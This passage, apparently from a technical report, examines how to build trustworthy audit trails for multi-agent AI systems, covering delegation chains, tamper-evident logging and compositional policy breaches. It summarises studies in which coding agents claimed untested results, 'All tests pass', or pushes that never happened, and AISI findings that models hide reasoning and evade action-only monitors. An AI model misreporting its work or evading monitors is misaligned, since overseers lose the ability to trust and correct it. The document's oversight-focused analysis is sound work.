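Now suppose the components share one list and delete items from it. Records 3, 5, 7 and 9 are replaced by a single list containing only the expired certificate. The backward query goes from the decision to the router and then to this list. It may also show that three components edited the list, but not what they removed, or even whether they removed anything.

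Kurady and colleagues argue that the breach is then impossible to detect, because the original count cannot be recovered from the trace. They are right about the trace, but the supervisor may still have the application and could run extraction on it again. The new run might well flag four exceptions. However, a model may not flag the same items twice, and someone may have updated it since. The new result would be evidence of what extraction finds today, which is weaker than a record of what it found at the time.

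The insurer can avoid the problem by keeping the exception and marking it as removed, along with the component, the time and the reason. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, calls this relation "invalidate". It shows that new information made an item unusable from a certain time, while the item stays in the record. In PROV, by contrast, invalidation marks the end of an entity's existence.

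Agents may keep using items after they are marked. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested three agents, an executor, a reviewer and a planner, that shared a store containing a revoked record. Each agent retrieved the record in all 810 cases. When the executor had taken an unsafe action based on the record and its decision was also in the store, the reviewer chose the same action in 341 of 354 runs. The insurer should therefore keep removed exceptions where a supervisor can query them but its agents can't retrieve them.

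### Influence, derivation and support

The backward query shows that loss reconciliation removed the past loss, but not whether the removal was justified. Wang and colleagues define nine relations between records, partly so that people don't confuse an input that affected an action with one that justified it.

Suppose that loss reconciliation read 20 old claims and concluded that one of them, for water damage, was the same event as the unclassified loss. It then wrote a note giving the old claim's date and amount as the reason for the removal. Four relations are relevant:

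- It *used* all 20 claims, because the harness supplied them.
- The water-damage claim *influenced* the removal if, without that claim, the component would have acted differently. The survey splits influence in two, depending on whether an input caused a step to happen at all or only changed how the agent carried it out.
- The note *was derived from* the water-damage claim, because its contents came from there.
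- The water-damage claim *supports* the removal if a third party who read both the claim and the unclassified loss would agree that they were the same event.

If the unclassified loss was actually a fire two years later, the water-damage claim still influenced the removal, and the note derived from that claim. But the claim does not support the removal, and a supervisor who accepted the note because it had a real source would miss the error. A claim can also support the removal without influencing it, for example if another of the 20 claims is the true match but the component ignored it.

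These relations need different kinds of evidence. Software can log which inputs a step used and what it generated. To establish influence, someone usually has to rerun the step with an input removed or changed, or track how information flowed through the system. One rerun of a language model may not be enough, because its answers can vary by chance. Support requires a judgement, and Wang and colleagues point out that reviewers will label the same link differently unless they agree beforehand on how strong the support must be.

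An agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence of why it made a decision. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on something in its memory without mentioning it. One of the example queries from Souza and colleagues retrieves a model's reply to understand the reasoning behind its decision. That query calls for caution, because the reply is a record of what the model wrote and may not show what changed its decision.

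The query on the insurance graph avoids most of these difficulties because it follows only "used" and "generated by" links. If the logging worked, a supervisor can rely on the query to show which exceptions disappeared and where. To decide whether the removals were justified, the supervisor still has to read the old claims, the addresses and the floor-area figures.

### The attribution gap

The insurance graph does not yet include any people. The insurer could add them with PROV's *actedOnBehalfOf* relation. For example, materiality classification might have acted on behalf of a coordinating agent, which acted on behalf of the underwriter who opened the review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a sequence of these links is the delegation chain.

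The paper uses the term "attribution gap" for valid calls that nobody can connect to a human-authorised task. The insurer's database might show that an account called "materiality-agent" changed an exception at 10:42 and had permission to do so. The record would be the same whether the underwriter had opened a review or the agent had picked up the wrong application.

A chain can break even if every component keeps a log. The components may use different formats and identifiers, so nobody can match their entries. An agent in the middle may summarise the task and leave out the limits the human set. Some logs may also have expired by the time someone investigates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when agents come from different organisations, each organisation can log its own side of an interaction, but nobody can join the two logs without shared infrastructure.

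A case number on every call would connect the calls to one application, but it wouldn't show who delegated what to whom. *Authorization Architectures* describes Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol that records the human's authorisation at the start of a session. Each agent then adds a signed record of its own hand-off. Other proposals build the delegation chain into the access token, so that an agent can't use its permission without presenting the chain. Both approaches depend on every agent in the chain taking part, which is hard to enforce when the agents come from different vendors.

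For work that crosses organisations, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that each organisation keep its own section of the log and that a shared identity system connect the sections. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that a credential does not show what an agent produced after receiving it, and therefore proposes separate signed evidence for each output and each delegation. In the strictest version, both organisations must agree to a delegation, so someone who steals the receiving organisation's key cannot fake one.

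A recorded delegation chain is useful before a breach as well as after one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that can withdraw a single delegation from the graph. Other users of a shared agent keep their access as long as an independent, valid chain still leads to the agent.

Even a perfect chain cannot prove what a person intended. A signature can show that the underwriter's key authorised a review, but not that the underwriter meant for three exceptions to disappear. *Authorization Architectures* calls this the intent gap. It argues that more cryptography cannot close the gap, and suggests asking a human before consequential actions. That should help, but Claude Code users approved nearly all such requests, so a recorded approval is also fairly weak evidence of intent.

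### Records of what happens between tool calls

An instruction can also be lost within a single agent. Suppose the underwriter tells the coordinating agent to report any change to the loss history. After a long run, the harness summarizes the conversation to save space and omits this instruction. The agent then lets loss reconciliation remove the past loss without reporting it. A log of tool calls would show the removal but not the instruction to report it.

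Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to make a record whenever it moves information from one place to another. They call these movements state transfers and identify eight types:

| Transfer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent receives information from a tool, file or website |
| Context assembly | The harness gathers rules, tool descriptions and memories into the model's input |
| Compaction | The harness shortens the earlier conversation, often by summarising it |
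| Memory write | The harness saves something for later runs |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved memories |
| Action | The agent changes something outside itself |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state |
| Delegation | The agent passes a task and some information to a sub-agent |

A transfer can go wrong by letting in unchecked content, losing something in a rewrite, or restoring only part of an earlier state. Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence of all three. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, methods for shortening conversations kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. Zhang and Yang studied rollbacks in which the server running the model kept data from an abandoned attempt. This data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

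Each state-transfer record identifies the inputs and outputs, who was responsible, which approval applied and which checks the harness ran. It also includes a hash of the previous record to help reveal tampering. For a compaction, the record lists which constraints survived and points to the full conversation. In the example above, the compaction record would show when the underwriter's instruction disappeared.

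Shah and Kathrotia tested the idea on 240 runs, half of them harmless and half with a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included dropped constraints, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks.

| Records available | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans for AI systems | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| State transfers, with simple automatic checks | 91.7% | 0% |
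| State transfers, with checks by a model as well | 98.3% | 0% |

These results are less impressive than they look. The authors planted faults of the kinds their records were designed to catch, so records that lacked the relevant information were bound to do badly. They also tested the system on controlled runs rather than in live use, and did not measure how well the model-based check works on real failures.

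The simple checks were fast, taking a median of between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds per transfer, depending on its type. The records were also small, averaging 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte, plus storage for the full text and any screenshots. With full records, the system traced 98.3% of the planted faults to the step where they began. Removing the fields that link inputs to outputs reduced this to 48.3%, a larger drop than from removing any other group of fields.

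### What the Model Context Protocol records

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool provider runs an MCP server, and the application that runs the agent, called the host, connects to it through a client. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes that the protocol standardises the messages between client and server but leaves much of the host's side unspecified, including whether a human has to approve a tool call before it runs.

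In the version of the Model Context Protocol released on 28 July 2026, each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, and requests sent over the web put the tool's name in a header (release announcement, Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore log the tool's name without opening the message, but must open it to log the arguments or the client's identity. The identity in the announcement's example is only a software name and version, "my-app" and "1.0". It does not identify the human principal, or which of several agents inside the application made the call. A Model Context Protocol changelog also recommends, but does not require, that clients identify themselves.

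The new version makes calls easier to connect by setting standard names for the fields that carry OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers. According to the Model Context Protocol's notes on the release candidate, a trace can now start in the host, follow a call through the server and any services behind it, and appear as a single tree of spans. This works only if each component passes the identifiers on and records its own spans.

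The same release removed sessions. Before that, a server could issue a session number that all later requests had to include, and investigators could have used this number to group calls. They now need a trace identifier, a case number or something similar. The release notes suggest that tools that keep information between calls should issue an identifier, such as a basket number, for the model to pass back as an ordinary argument. A log of tool arguments would then include the identifier automatically.

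MCP's developers are phasing out its logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year, and recommend OpenTelemetry as a replacement. This is a smaller loss for evidence trails than it sounds, because the Agentic AI Foundation describes the feature as log messages from the server to the client, and such messages need not include the principal, the policy or the approval.

Some human decisions pass through the protocol. For example, if a server needs confirmation before it deletes three files, it returns a question, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached. A recorder at the client or gateway could store both the question and the answer. It would not capture an approval that the host collected before making the call, so the host would have to record that separately.

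Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, welcomes the release's support for central control over which agents can reach which systems, but argues that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. This slightly understates the support for tracing, given the new standard fields, but the main point seems right. An insurer could adopt the new version in full and still have no record of who authorised a review or which version of the guidelines applied. It would have to add these records in its own harness and ensure that every tool passes on the application number.

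## Whether the record can be trusted

Suppose the insurer kept the original list of four exceptions, the three removals and the links between them, and the supervisor opens these records some weeks later. An employee might have edited them since, or an agent might have written a false entry in the first place. Cryptography is good at exposing edits but does very little about entries that were false from the start.

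### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rate the protection of a record on a scale from 0 to 3. The weaknesses in the last column follow from how each level works.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | None, as in an ordinary database table | Anyone with write access can change an entry without leaving a sign |
| 1, append-only | The store accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones | An administrator who gets around the store's rules may leave no sign either |
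| 2, hash-chained | Each entry is tied mathematically to the one before it | Someone who can rewrite all the later entries can hide a change |
| 3, signed | A secret key signs the entries, and outsiders can check the signatures | Whoever holds the key can sign a rewritten version |

Levels 2 and 3 are tamper-evident, meaning a checker can detect changes but the system may not prevent them. An attacker could still delete the whole file, so the insurer also needs backup copies.

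Tamper-evident records seem to be rare in agent systems. Nian and colleagues found them in only two of the approaches they compared, and Wang and colleagues found no mention of them for the tracing systems they surveyed. Both groups worked from published descriptions, so some commercial products may keep such records without either group having seen it.

### A chain of three records

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. The method assumes that an attacker cannot find two texts with the same hash.

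In a hash chain, each hash covers the current record and the previous hash:

h_i = H(record_i, h_(i−1))

With an agreed starting value h_0, the hashes for three records are:

h_1 = H(record_1, h_0)

h_2 = H(record_2, h_1)

h_3 = H(record_3, h_2)

So h_3 depends on all three records. Suppose record 2 originally named claim 118 as the duplicate of the past loss, and an employee changes this to claim 204. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters; a real hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, has 64.

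| Record | Contents after the edit | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normalization merged the two locations | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Loss reconciliation removed the past loss as a duplicate of claim 204 | a94b | 03d8 |
| 3 | Materiality classification marked the floor-area discrepancy as immaterial | 5f20 | e6b7 |

Record 1 still matches, but record 2 does not because its contents have changed. Record 3 doesn't match either, although nobody touched it, because its hash depends on the hash of record 2. The supervisor can trace the mismatches to record 2 but can't recover the original claim number from the hashes.

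### Why the end of the chain needs protection

The employee can hide the edit by replacing a94b with 03d8 and 5f20 with e6b7, so that every stored hash matches again. A computer can recompute even a long chain in almost no time, so a hash chain by itself only reveals edits by people who can't rewrite the rest of the file.

A copy of the final hash kept outside the insurer makes a rewritten chain detectable. If the insurer sent 5f20 to an auditor on the day of the review, the auditor can see that the rewritten chain, which ends in e6b7, does not match. The auditor needs to keep only that hash, not the records.

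A signature also works if the employee doesn't have the key. The insurer's software signs 5f20 with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The employee can compute e6b7 but can't sign it. The employee could still remove record 3 and present the first two as the complete chain, with an older signature on a94b. To notice this, the supervisor needs to know how many records there should be or what the latest hash was.

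Signatures offer little protection against the organisation that owns the key. If the insurer wants to rewrite the file after a breach, it can sign the new version as easily as the old one. The top level of Nian and colleagues' scale is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, at least when the organisation under investigation signs its own records. An outside copy does protect against this, provided the insurer can't persuade the person holding it to change it.

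### Checking one record among millions

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the party keeping the log cannot be trusted. That party regularly publishes a signed hash covering every entry so far, and auditors ask it to prove that the log is still consistent with the hashes it has published.

These proofs are slow with a hash chain, because the auditor has to work through all the records between the one in question and the published hash. Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree instead. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the idea with four records. In slightly different notation, the tree looks like this:

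a = H(record_1), b = H(record_2), c = H(record_3), d = H(record_4)

ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d)

top = H(ab, cd)

A change to any record changes every hash above it, including the top one. To check record 3, the auditor needs only that record and the hashes d and ab, so records 1, 2 and 4 can stay private. The auditor computes c from the record, cd from c and d, and the top hash from ab and cd, then compares the result with the published top hash.

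Each extra layer of hashing doubles the number of records the log can hold, so 80 million records need only 27 layers. For a log of this size, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen record was present, while a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their design can also prove that today's log contains everything in last week's log, in the same order. On the hardware of the time, one processor core could add 1,750 records per second, or 10,500 if the signing happened elsewhere.

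These safeguards work only if someone checks the records. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the party keeping the log knows that nobody will audit a particular entry, it can change that entry without being caught. It could also show different versions of the log to different auditors, so the auditors need to compare the hashes they received. If an insurer signs every record but never verifies the signatures, they won't alert it to a changed record.

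### What a valid signature leaves open

If all the hashes and signatures are correct and the supervisor trusts whoever held the key, the supervisor knows that nobody has changed the entries since the software signed them, but much else about the record remains uncertain.

An entry may have been false when the agent wrote it. If loss reconciliation matched the past loss to the wrong claim, the signed entry still contains that mistake. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could "insert garbage" into their log. Their system only ensures that nobody can secretly hide or change those entries afterwards.

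The record may also be incomplete. A chain breaks if someone deletes an entry from the middle, but it stays intact if the harness never recorded the event. This is another reason to keep the database's record as well as the harness's. Comparing the two can reveal a missing entry, for example if the database shows four changes to the application and the harness recorded only three.

Finally, the named agent may not be the one that acted. If the normalization, loss reconciliation and materiality classification agents all use the same account and signing key, a valid signature shows only that something with access to the key made the entry. Any of the three could have supplied the agent's name. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that an agent that signs records should use a key tied to its own identity, and never a long-lived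 shared key. The question is then who had access to that key, which is usually easier to answer.

### Who or what wrote the entry

Wang and colleagues separate the protection of a record from its origin. They distinguish links that the software recorded as it ran, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared itself. The insurance case could contain all of these:

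| Origin | Example | How a supervisor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the software | The harness supplied 20 old claims to loss reconciliation | Compare the harness's log with the claims database |
| Inferred afterwards | Loss reconciliation would have kept the exception if it had not seen the water-damage claim | Rerun the step without that claim |
| Declared by the agent | "The past loss duplicates the water-damage claim" | Read both and compare them |

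They consider declared links the weakest. Inferred links can be good evidence, but they are only as good as the method behind them, and an evidence trail should label them as inferences. Otherwise, a supervisor may mistake a model's guess about the cause of a breach for something the harness observed.

Signing an entry does not raise its rank in this table. The agent's note about the duplicate claim would still be only the agent's account of its own work, however strong its cryptographic protection. An unsigned database log might be more informative about what happened, even though it is easier to alter.

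### The agent's report on its own work

People who use coding agents often rely on the summary that the agent writes at the end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the logs of real developers' sessions. The collection contained 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 5,115 of the sessions had both a summary and a comparable log.

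On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omissions are unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and a summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. But a supervisor who has only the report doesn't see most of the evidence.

They also asked a language model to infer from each report which types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. The model's lists scored an average of 0.20 against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete when a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is a weak warning sign that this will happen.

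Some reports contained claims that the log did not support. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files, not run any tests. In another, it reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface should link a claim like "all tests pass" to the action that verified it, and mark the claim if there is no such action. This seems like a good idea for other agents too, such as one that reports that an application meets the guidelines.

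It is hard to estimate how common such false claims are. A language model judged 35.3% of the claims unsupported, but it agreed with a human on only 56% of a sample of 99 claims. The model judged 67% of that sample supported and the human 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from the 35.3% figure. The sample does not give a good overall rate either, because they chose it to cover the model's different verdicts.

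### Reports that resemble the abandoned plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They reduced the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) to sequences of action types, and calculated:

drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both lists in the same order, possibly with gaps, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run tests. It reads twice, writes once and never runs the tests, but reports that it read, wrote and ran tests. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the drift is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

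Across the 2,327 sessions with all three sequences, median drift was exactly zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly and closer to the plan when agents abandoned them.

Some of this correlation may come from the way it was measured, because a log that lacks the planned steps will often lack the reported ones too. Session length is an unlikely explanation, since controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result. The measure is also coarse, with only six types of action and a median of four claims per report. It doesn't show that agents intend to mislead anyone. All the sessions involved coding, and about 83% came from Claude Code, so agents that handle insurance applications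 might behave differently.

A supervisor is most likely to need an accurate report when a session did not go as planned, but those are the sessions where the report looks more like the plan. It would be safer to start from the log and use the report to find claims worth checking.

### Reasoning text

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Wang and colleagues class this text as declared, so it has the same weakness as any other explanation an agent gives of its own decision.

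The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

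*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning text when told to, though they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

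These results mean that when the reasoning text doesn't mention something, this is only weak evidence that the agent didn't consider it. If materiality classification wrote nothing about the escalation threshold before it marked the floor-area discrepancy as immaterial, it might still have considered the threshold. If it did write that one fewer exception would avoid senior review, the supervisor should examine the removal more closely, but the log would still be better evidence of what the agent did.

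Logs of an agent's actions cannot fully replace records of its reasoning, because somebody has to interpret them. In AISI's tests with simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, recent models more often evaded a monitor that read only their actions. An insurer has good reason to keep both kinds of record.

### What signed records cost

Nian and colleagues tested signed records with Aegis, a gateway their own group built. When an agent requests a tool call, Aegis extracts the text from the request, looks for signs of danger and applies the organisation's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain and signs the record, which puts it at level 3.

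Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were below 23.1 milliseconds. These figures cover the whole check, including sending the request to the gateway and applying the policies. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay, and speed is a poor reason to leave records unsigned.

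False alarms could be a bigger problem. Aegis raised them on six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, an insurer whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would have about 120 false alarms to deal with daily. These alarms come from the guard, though, and an organisation could sign its records without blocking any calls. The test calls were fairly simple, such as database queries and file reads, so the rate in a real company could be quite different.

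Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the same evaluation, but the researchers chose the attacks and built the gateway, so an independent test would be more convincing. Aegis's records also identify the agent that made a call better than they identify the people and agents who delegated the work, so the insurer would still have to record the delegation chain separately.

### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

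Sometimes no log survives, as when an employee pastes an agent's answer into an email and a year later only the email is left. *When Only the Final Text Survives* proposes a fallback, implicit execution tracing, which hides a signal in the text.

Each agent has a secret key. As the agent writes, the software uses this key to make some words slightly more likely and others slightly less likely. A reader doesn't notice, but an auditor who has the keys can measure which agent's key best fits each stretch of text. The auditor's software marks a boundary where the best-fitting key changes.

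In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the same task, assigned 74% to 84% correctly. The signals had no clear effect on the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on arithmetic and school maths problems.

Working out which agent caused a failure was much harder. The researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs, used the hidden signals to restore them, and asked a language model to name the responsible agent. It was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on how it searched the transcript, compared with at most 4.17% without the signals. That is a weak baseline, since a model can hardly name the right agent from a transcript that contains no names. With the original names intact, the same procedures were right in about 33% to 54%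 of cases, so much of the difficulty does not come from missing names.

A method that identifies the wrong agent three times out of four may indicate where to look, but it can't support a finding of responsibility. The method must be in place before the text is written, and it requires control over how the model selects words, which customers of a hosted model often lack. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal in the text, and the researchers did not test whether someone could forge another agent's signal.

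This method would be almost useless for the insurance application, because the removed exceptions left no text in the final list for the auditor to attribute. Nian and colleagues, whose group also developed the method, agree that it is no substitute for good logs and can't repair records after tampering.

### Draft standards for agent records

Two proposals for agent records appeared in 2026 as Internet-Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An Internet-Draft is a working document, valid for at most six months, and its publication does not mean the IETF endorses it.

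*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for the records. Sharif intends it to become a standard, but so far it is one person's draft. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The format requires a SHA-256 hash chain for each session and makes signatures optional. A closing record should contain the number of records and a hash that covers the session, which an organisation can store elsewhere. Checking the chain against that stored copy would show whether someone had rewritten it or cut off its end.

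If the software writes "approved" after an action, the entry does not prove that any check took place beforehand. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif's draft would therefore require one record before any action that changes something outside the agent, and another afterwards with the result. If the insurer followed this rule, each removal of an exception would leave two records.

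Sharif's draft lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own records, but recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway, for other agents. Sharif argues that a separate recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. This is too optimistic if the same company runs both the agent and the gateway, since the company may well have such an incentive.

In a draft published in May 2026, Kuehlewind, of Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, describe an architecture in which the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own side of an interaction, with shared identifiers to connect the records. If an agent reports that it created a calendar entry, the calendar service should have a matching record. The draft is an informational document and leaves the exact formats for later. That version expired on 19 November.

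Combining attestation with a transparency log protects a record in two ways. Attestation provides evidence about the software and environment that produced the record, which helps a supervisor judge whether it is authentic. A transparency log is a public or shared log that can only be added to. It issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. For important actions, the record should go to the log before it leaves the organisation's systems, or as soon as the network allows.

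Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the components work together to deceive the auditor. It also doesn't make the model behind the agent behave well.

### Privacy

A record detailed enough to explain a breach will often contain personal information. The insurance trail would include addresses and past losses, and perhaps the applicant's letters. Data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, and sometimes to erase it on request. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and list redaction, restricted access and selective recording as possible answers, but they do not establish which would leave enough evidence for an audit.

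Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record and stores their hashes instead. An organisation that needs the originals has to keep them in a separate system with its own access controls. The supervisor can hash the stored list of exceptions and check that the result matches the hash in the audit record. But if the insurer deletes the list, nobody can recover the four exceptions from the hash, or even tell that there were four.

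Hashing also protects short, predictable data less well than the draft suggests. The draft states that nobody can reverse the hash of a record's full content, which is reasonable for a long letter. But if a record contains only a floor area, someone who knows its format could hash every plausible number and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the data before hashing prevents this.

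When someone asks for erasure, Sharif would replace the record with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and place in the chain. The tombstone also stores the original record's hash so that the next record still matches. This is a reasonable compromise, but someone hiding a breach could also use it. The tombstone shows that someone deleted a record and gave a reason, but not whether the reason was genuine. The insurer should therefore require a second person to approve each erasure.

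Crosby and Wallach describe a stronger check for routine deletion. In their design, log entries carry labels, and whoever keeps the log can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted. This would work for a rule such as "delete closed applications after a fixed period", but not for a request that requires someone to judge each record.

Records can reveal a lot even without any content. Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that the identifiers connecting a trail also let outside services track a user's activity across services, and that registering a hash in a transparency log reveals that something happened at that time. They suggest using different identifiers for different services, or replacing the delegation chain with a meaningless code when a request leaves the organisation. The organisation keeps the key to the code, so an auditor can still reconstruct the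 chain with the organisation's help.

Redaction causes a more direct problem in the insurance case. If the insurer replaced the addresses with placeholders, the trail could still show that normalization had merged two locations into one, but the supervisor could no longer check the addresses. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend support for encrypting sensitive content so that only a particular auditor can read it. Encryption seems better than redaction here because the supervisor could still check the merge, and other people who use the trail would not see where the applicant's property is.

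## How several permitted steps add up to a breach

Suppose the insurer's records are complete and unaltered. The supervisor reviews the application with four exceptions one step at a time and finds nothing wrong at any step. If the outcome still violated the insurer's policy, it was a joint breach, which is a violation that several agents or steps produce together even though each passed its own check.

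### A definition

Let x_i be everything that the check on step i can see, C_i the check itself, and P the policy for the whole run. A run of n steps is a joint breach if:

C_i(x_i) = pass for every step i, but P(x_1, ..., x_n) = fail

Kurady and colleagues call this a compositional policy violation, but only if every component did its own job correctly. If the router had misread its threshold, that would be an ordinary bug, which a better test of the router could catch. Testing steps one at a time can't catch a joint breach, because the evidence isn't in x_i.

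In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) give the example of a financial firm with an information barrier between its advisers, who know about pending deals, and its traders. An advisory agent reads data about a deal, which its permissions allow. It then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply contains information related to the same deal. The advisory agent now holds both sets of information, which the barrier should have prevented, but neither agent broke its own rules.

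The paper defines a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. An ordinary permission list ignores the steps so far, so it can block an agent from sending email altogether, but it can't block email only after the agent has read a confidential file. The paper has no experiments, though this part of the argument hardly needs any.

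### Four types of joint breach

Kurady and colleagues describe four types, and each needs a different repair.

| Type | Example | Evidence missing from each check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Three components each remove one exception, and a count of four reaches the router as one | How the count of one came from the original four | Trace the count back from the decision to the original list |
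| Threshold laundering | An account passes a $250,000 limit with $210,000 of past losses, and a later document adds $75,000 | The final total, at the step that has the rule | Apply the same rule again to the final total |
| Cumulative sum violation | An agent makes three purchases of $90 under a daily limit of $250 | The running total | Add a check on the total |
| Context collapse | Summaries leave a human reviewer with one of five relevant facts | The facts that earlier summaries dropped | Decide again from the original submission |

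The names suggest misconduct, but no component in these examples is trying to get round a rule.

In the insurance example of authority creep, any single removal leaves three exceptions, so the application would still go to a senior person. The second removal takes the number of exceptions below the threshold, and which component makes that removal depends only on the order in which the components run. This makes it awkward to divide responsibility between them. Moving the router wouldn't help either, because it is already at the point where the insurer decides on escalation.

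In the threshold-laundering example, the account ends up with $285,000 of losses over five years. The insurer's policy requires a manager to see any account with losses above $250,000, but this one gets an automatic quote. The referral check did not have the second document, and the step that read that document had no referral rule. Kurady and colleagues accept that running the referral check last would work for one quantity, but object that losses, premium and exposure can become final at different steps. An insurer could instead run all the checks together just before it commits to a quote, which is close to what they recommend.

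The three purchases total $270, and each is below a separate limit of $100 per purchase. No existing check can be run again, because nothing in the workflow adds up the day's spending. The total can also combine different kinds of quantity. For example, a loan application might meet separate limits on income, amount and debt while its combined risk score, which no component calculates, is too high. US banking law has long had a similar rule, which forbids splitting up transactions to avoid reporting requirements.

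Context collapse is the most worrying type for anyone who relies on human review. In an insurance example, the original submission contains five important facts: a business classification that could mean very different rates, an unverified sprinkler certificate, a large past loss under investigation, a gap in earlier coverage, and pending litigation. The first summary drops the certificate. The next drops the gap and the litigation, and lists the loss as "$180K" but omits the investigation. The final packet contains only the classification. The underwriter reads it carefully and approves an application that should have been referred.

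Each summary is faithful to the text it condensed, so comparing the two reveals no errors. The trail would also correctly show that an authorised person reviewed the file. Kurady and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues on financial documents, in which one round of compression cut the share of facts that put other facts in context from 25% to 9%. Longer summaries may not help much, since a larger length budget barely changed how often summaries altered the decision. The proposed repair is to decide again from the original submission, which saves little compared with not automating the work. An insurer might get part of the benefit by listing for the reviewer what the summaries left out.

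The four types are a useful checklist, but nobody knows how common they are. Kurady and colleagues invented their examples and report no experiments, even on the detector they propose. Three of the four authors list a company address, so they may have a commercial interest in such detectors. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that checking a whole trace is an old technique, and present the types of failure as their contribution.

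### Recounting from the original records

When checking the whole run, the detector should above all recompute the count or total from the original records, using the policy's own definition, and never accept a number that the workflow has already processed. It also shouldn't reach a verdict from part of the history if the policy concerns all of it.

For the purchases and the past losses, this is just addition. It can still go wrong in several ways.

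A recount is impossible if a component deleted the exceptions it removed instead of marking them.

The records may also be spread across several people or accounts that the system doesn't connect. If the purchasing agent uses three accounts, the recount gives three daily totals of $90, each well within the limit. More detailed records of each purchase wouldn't help unless something connected the accounts.

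The trace may be missing some of the relevant history. An agent might have saved a note in its memory that the sprinkler certificate was fine, then relied on that note a week later. If the software doesn't record what the agent retrieves from memory, the recount will miss the note.

A recount can also wrongly show a breach. Suppose the later document reports a $75,000 claim that was already counted in the $210,000 under a different claim number. Adding the two gives $285,000, but the true total is still $210,000, which is within the limit.

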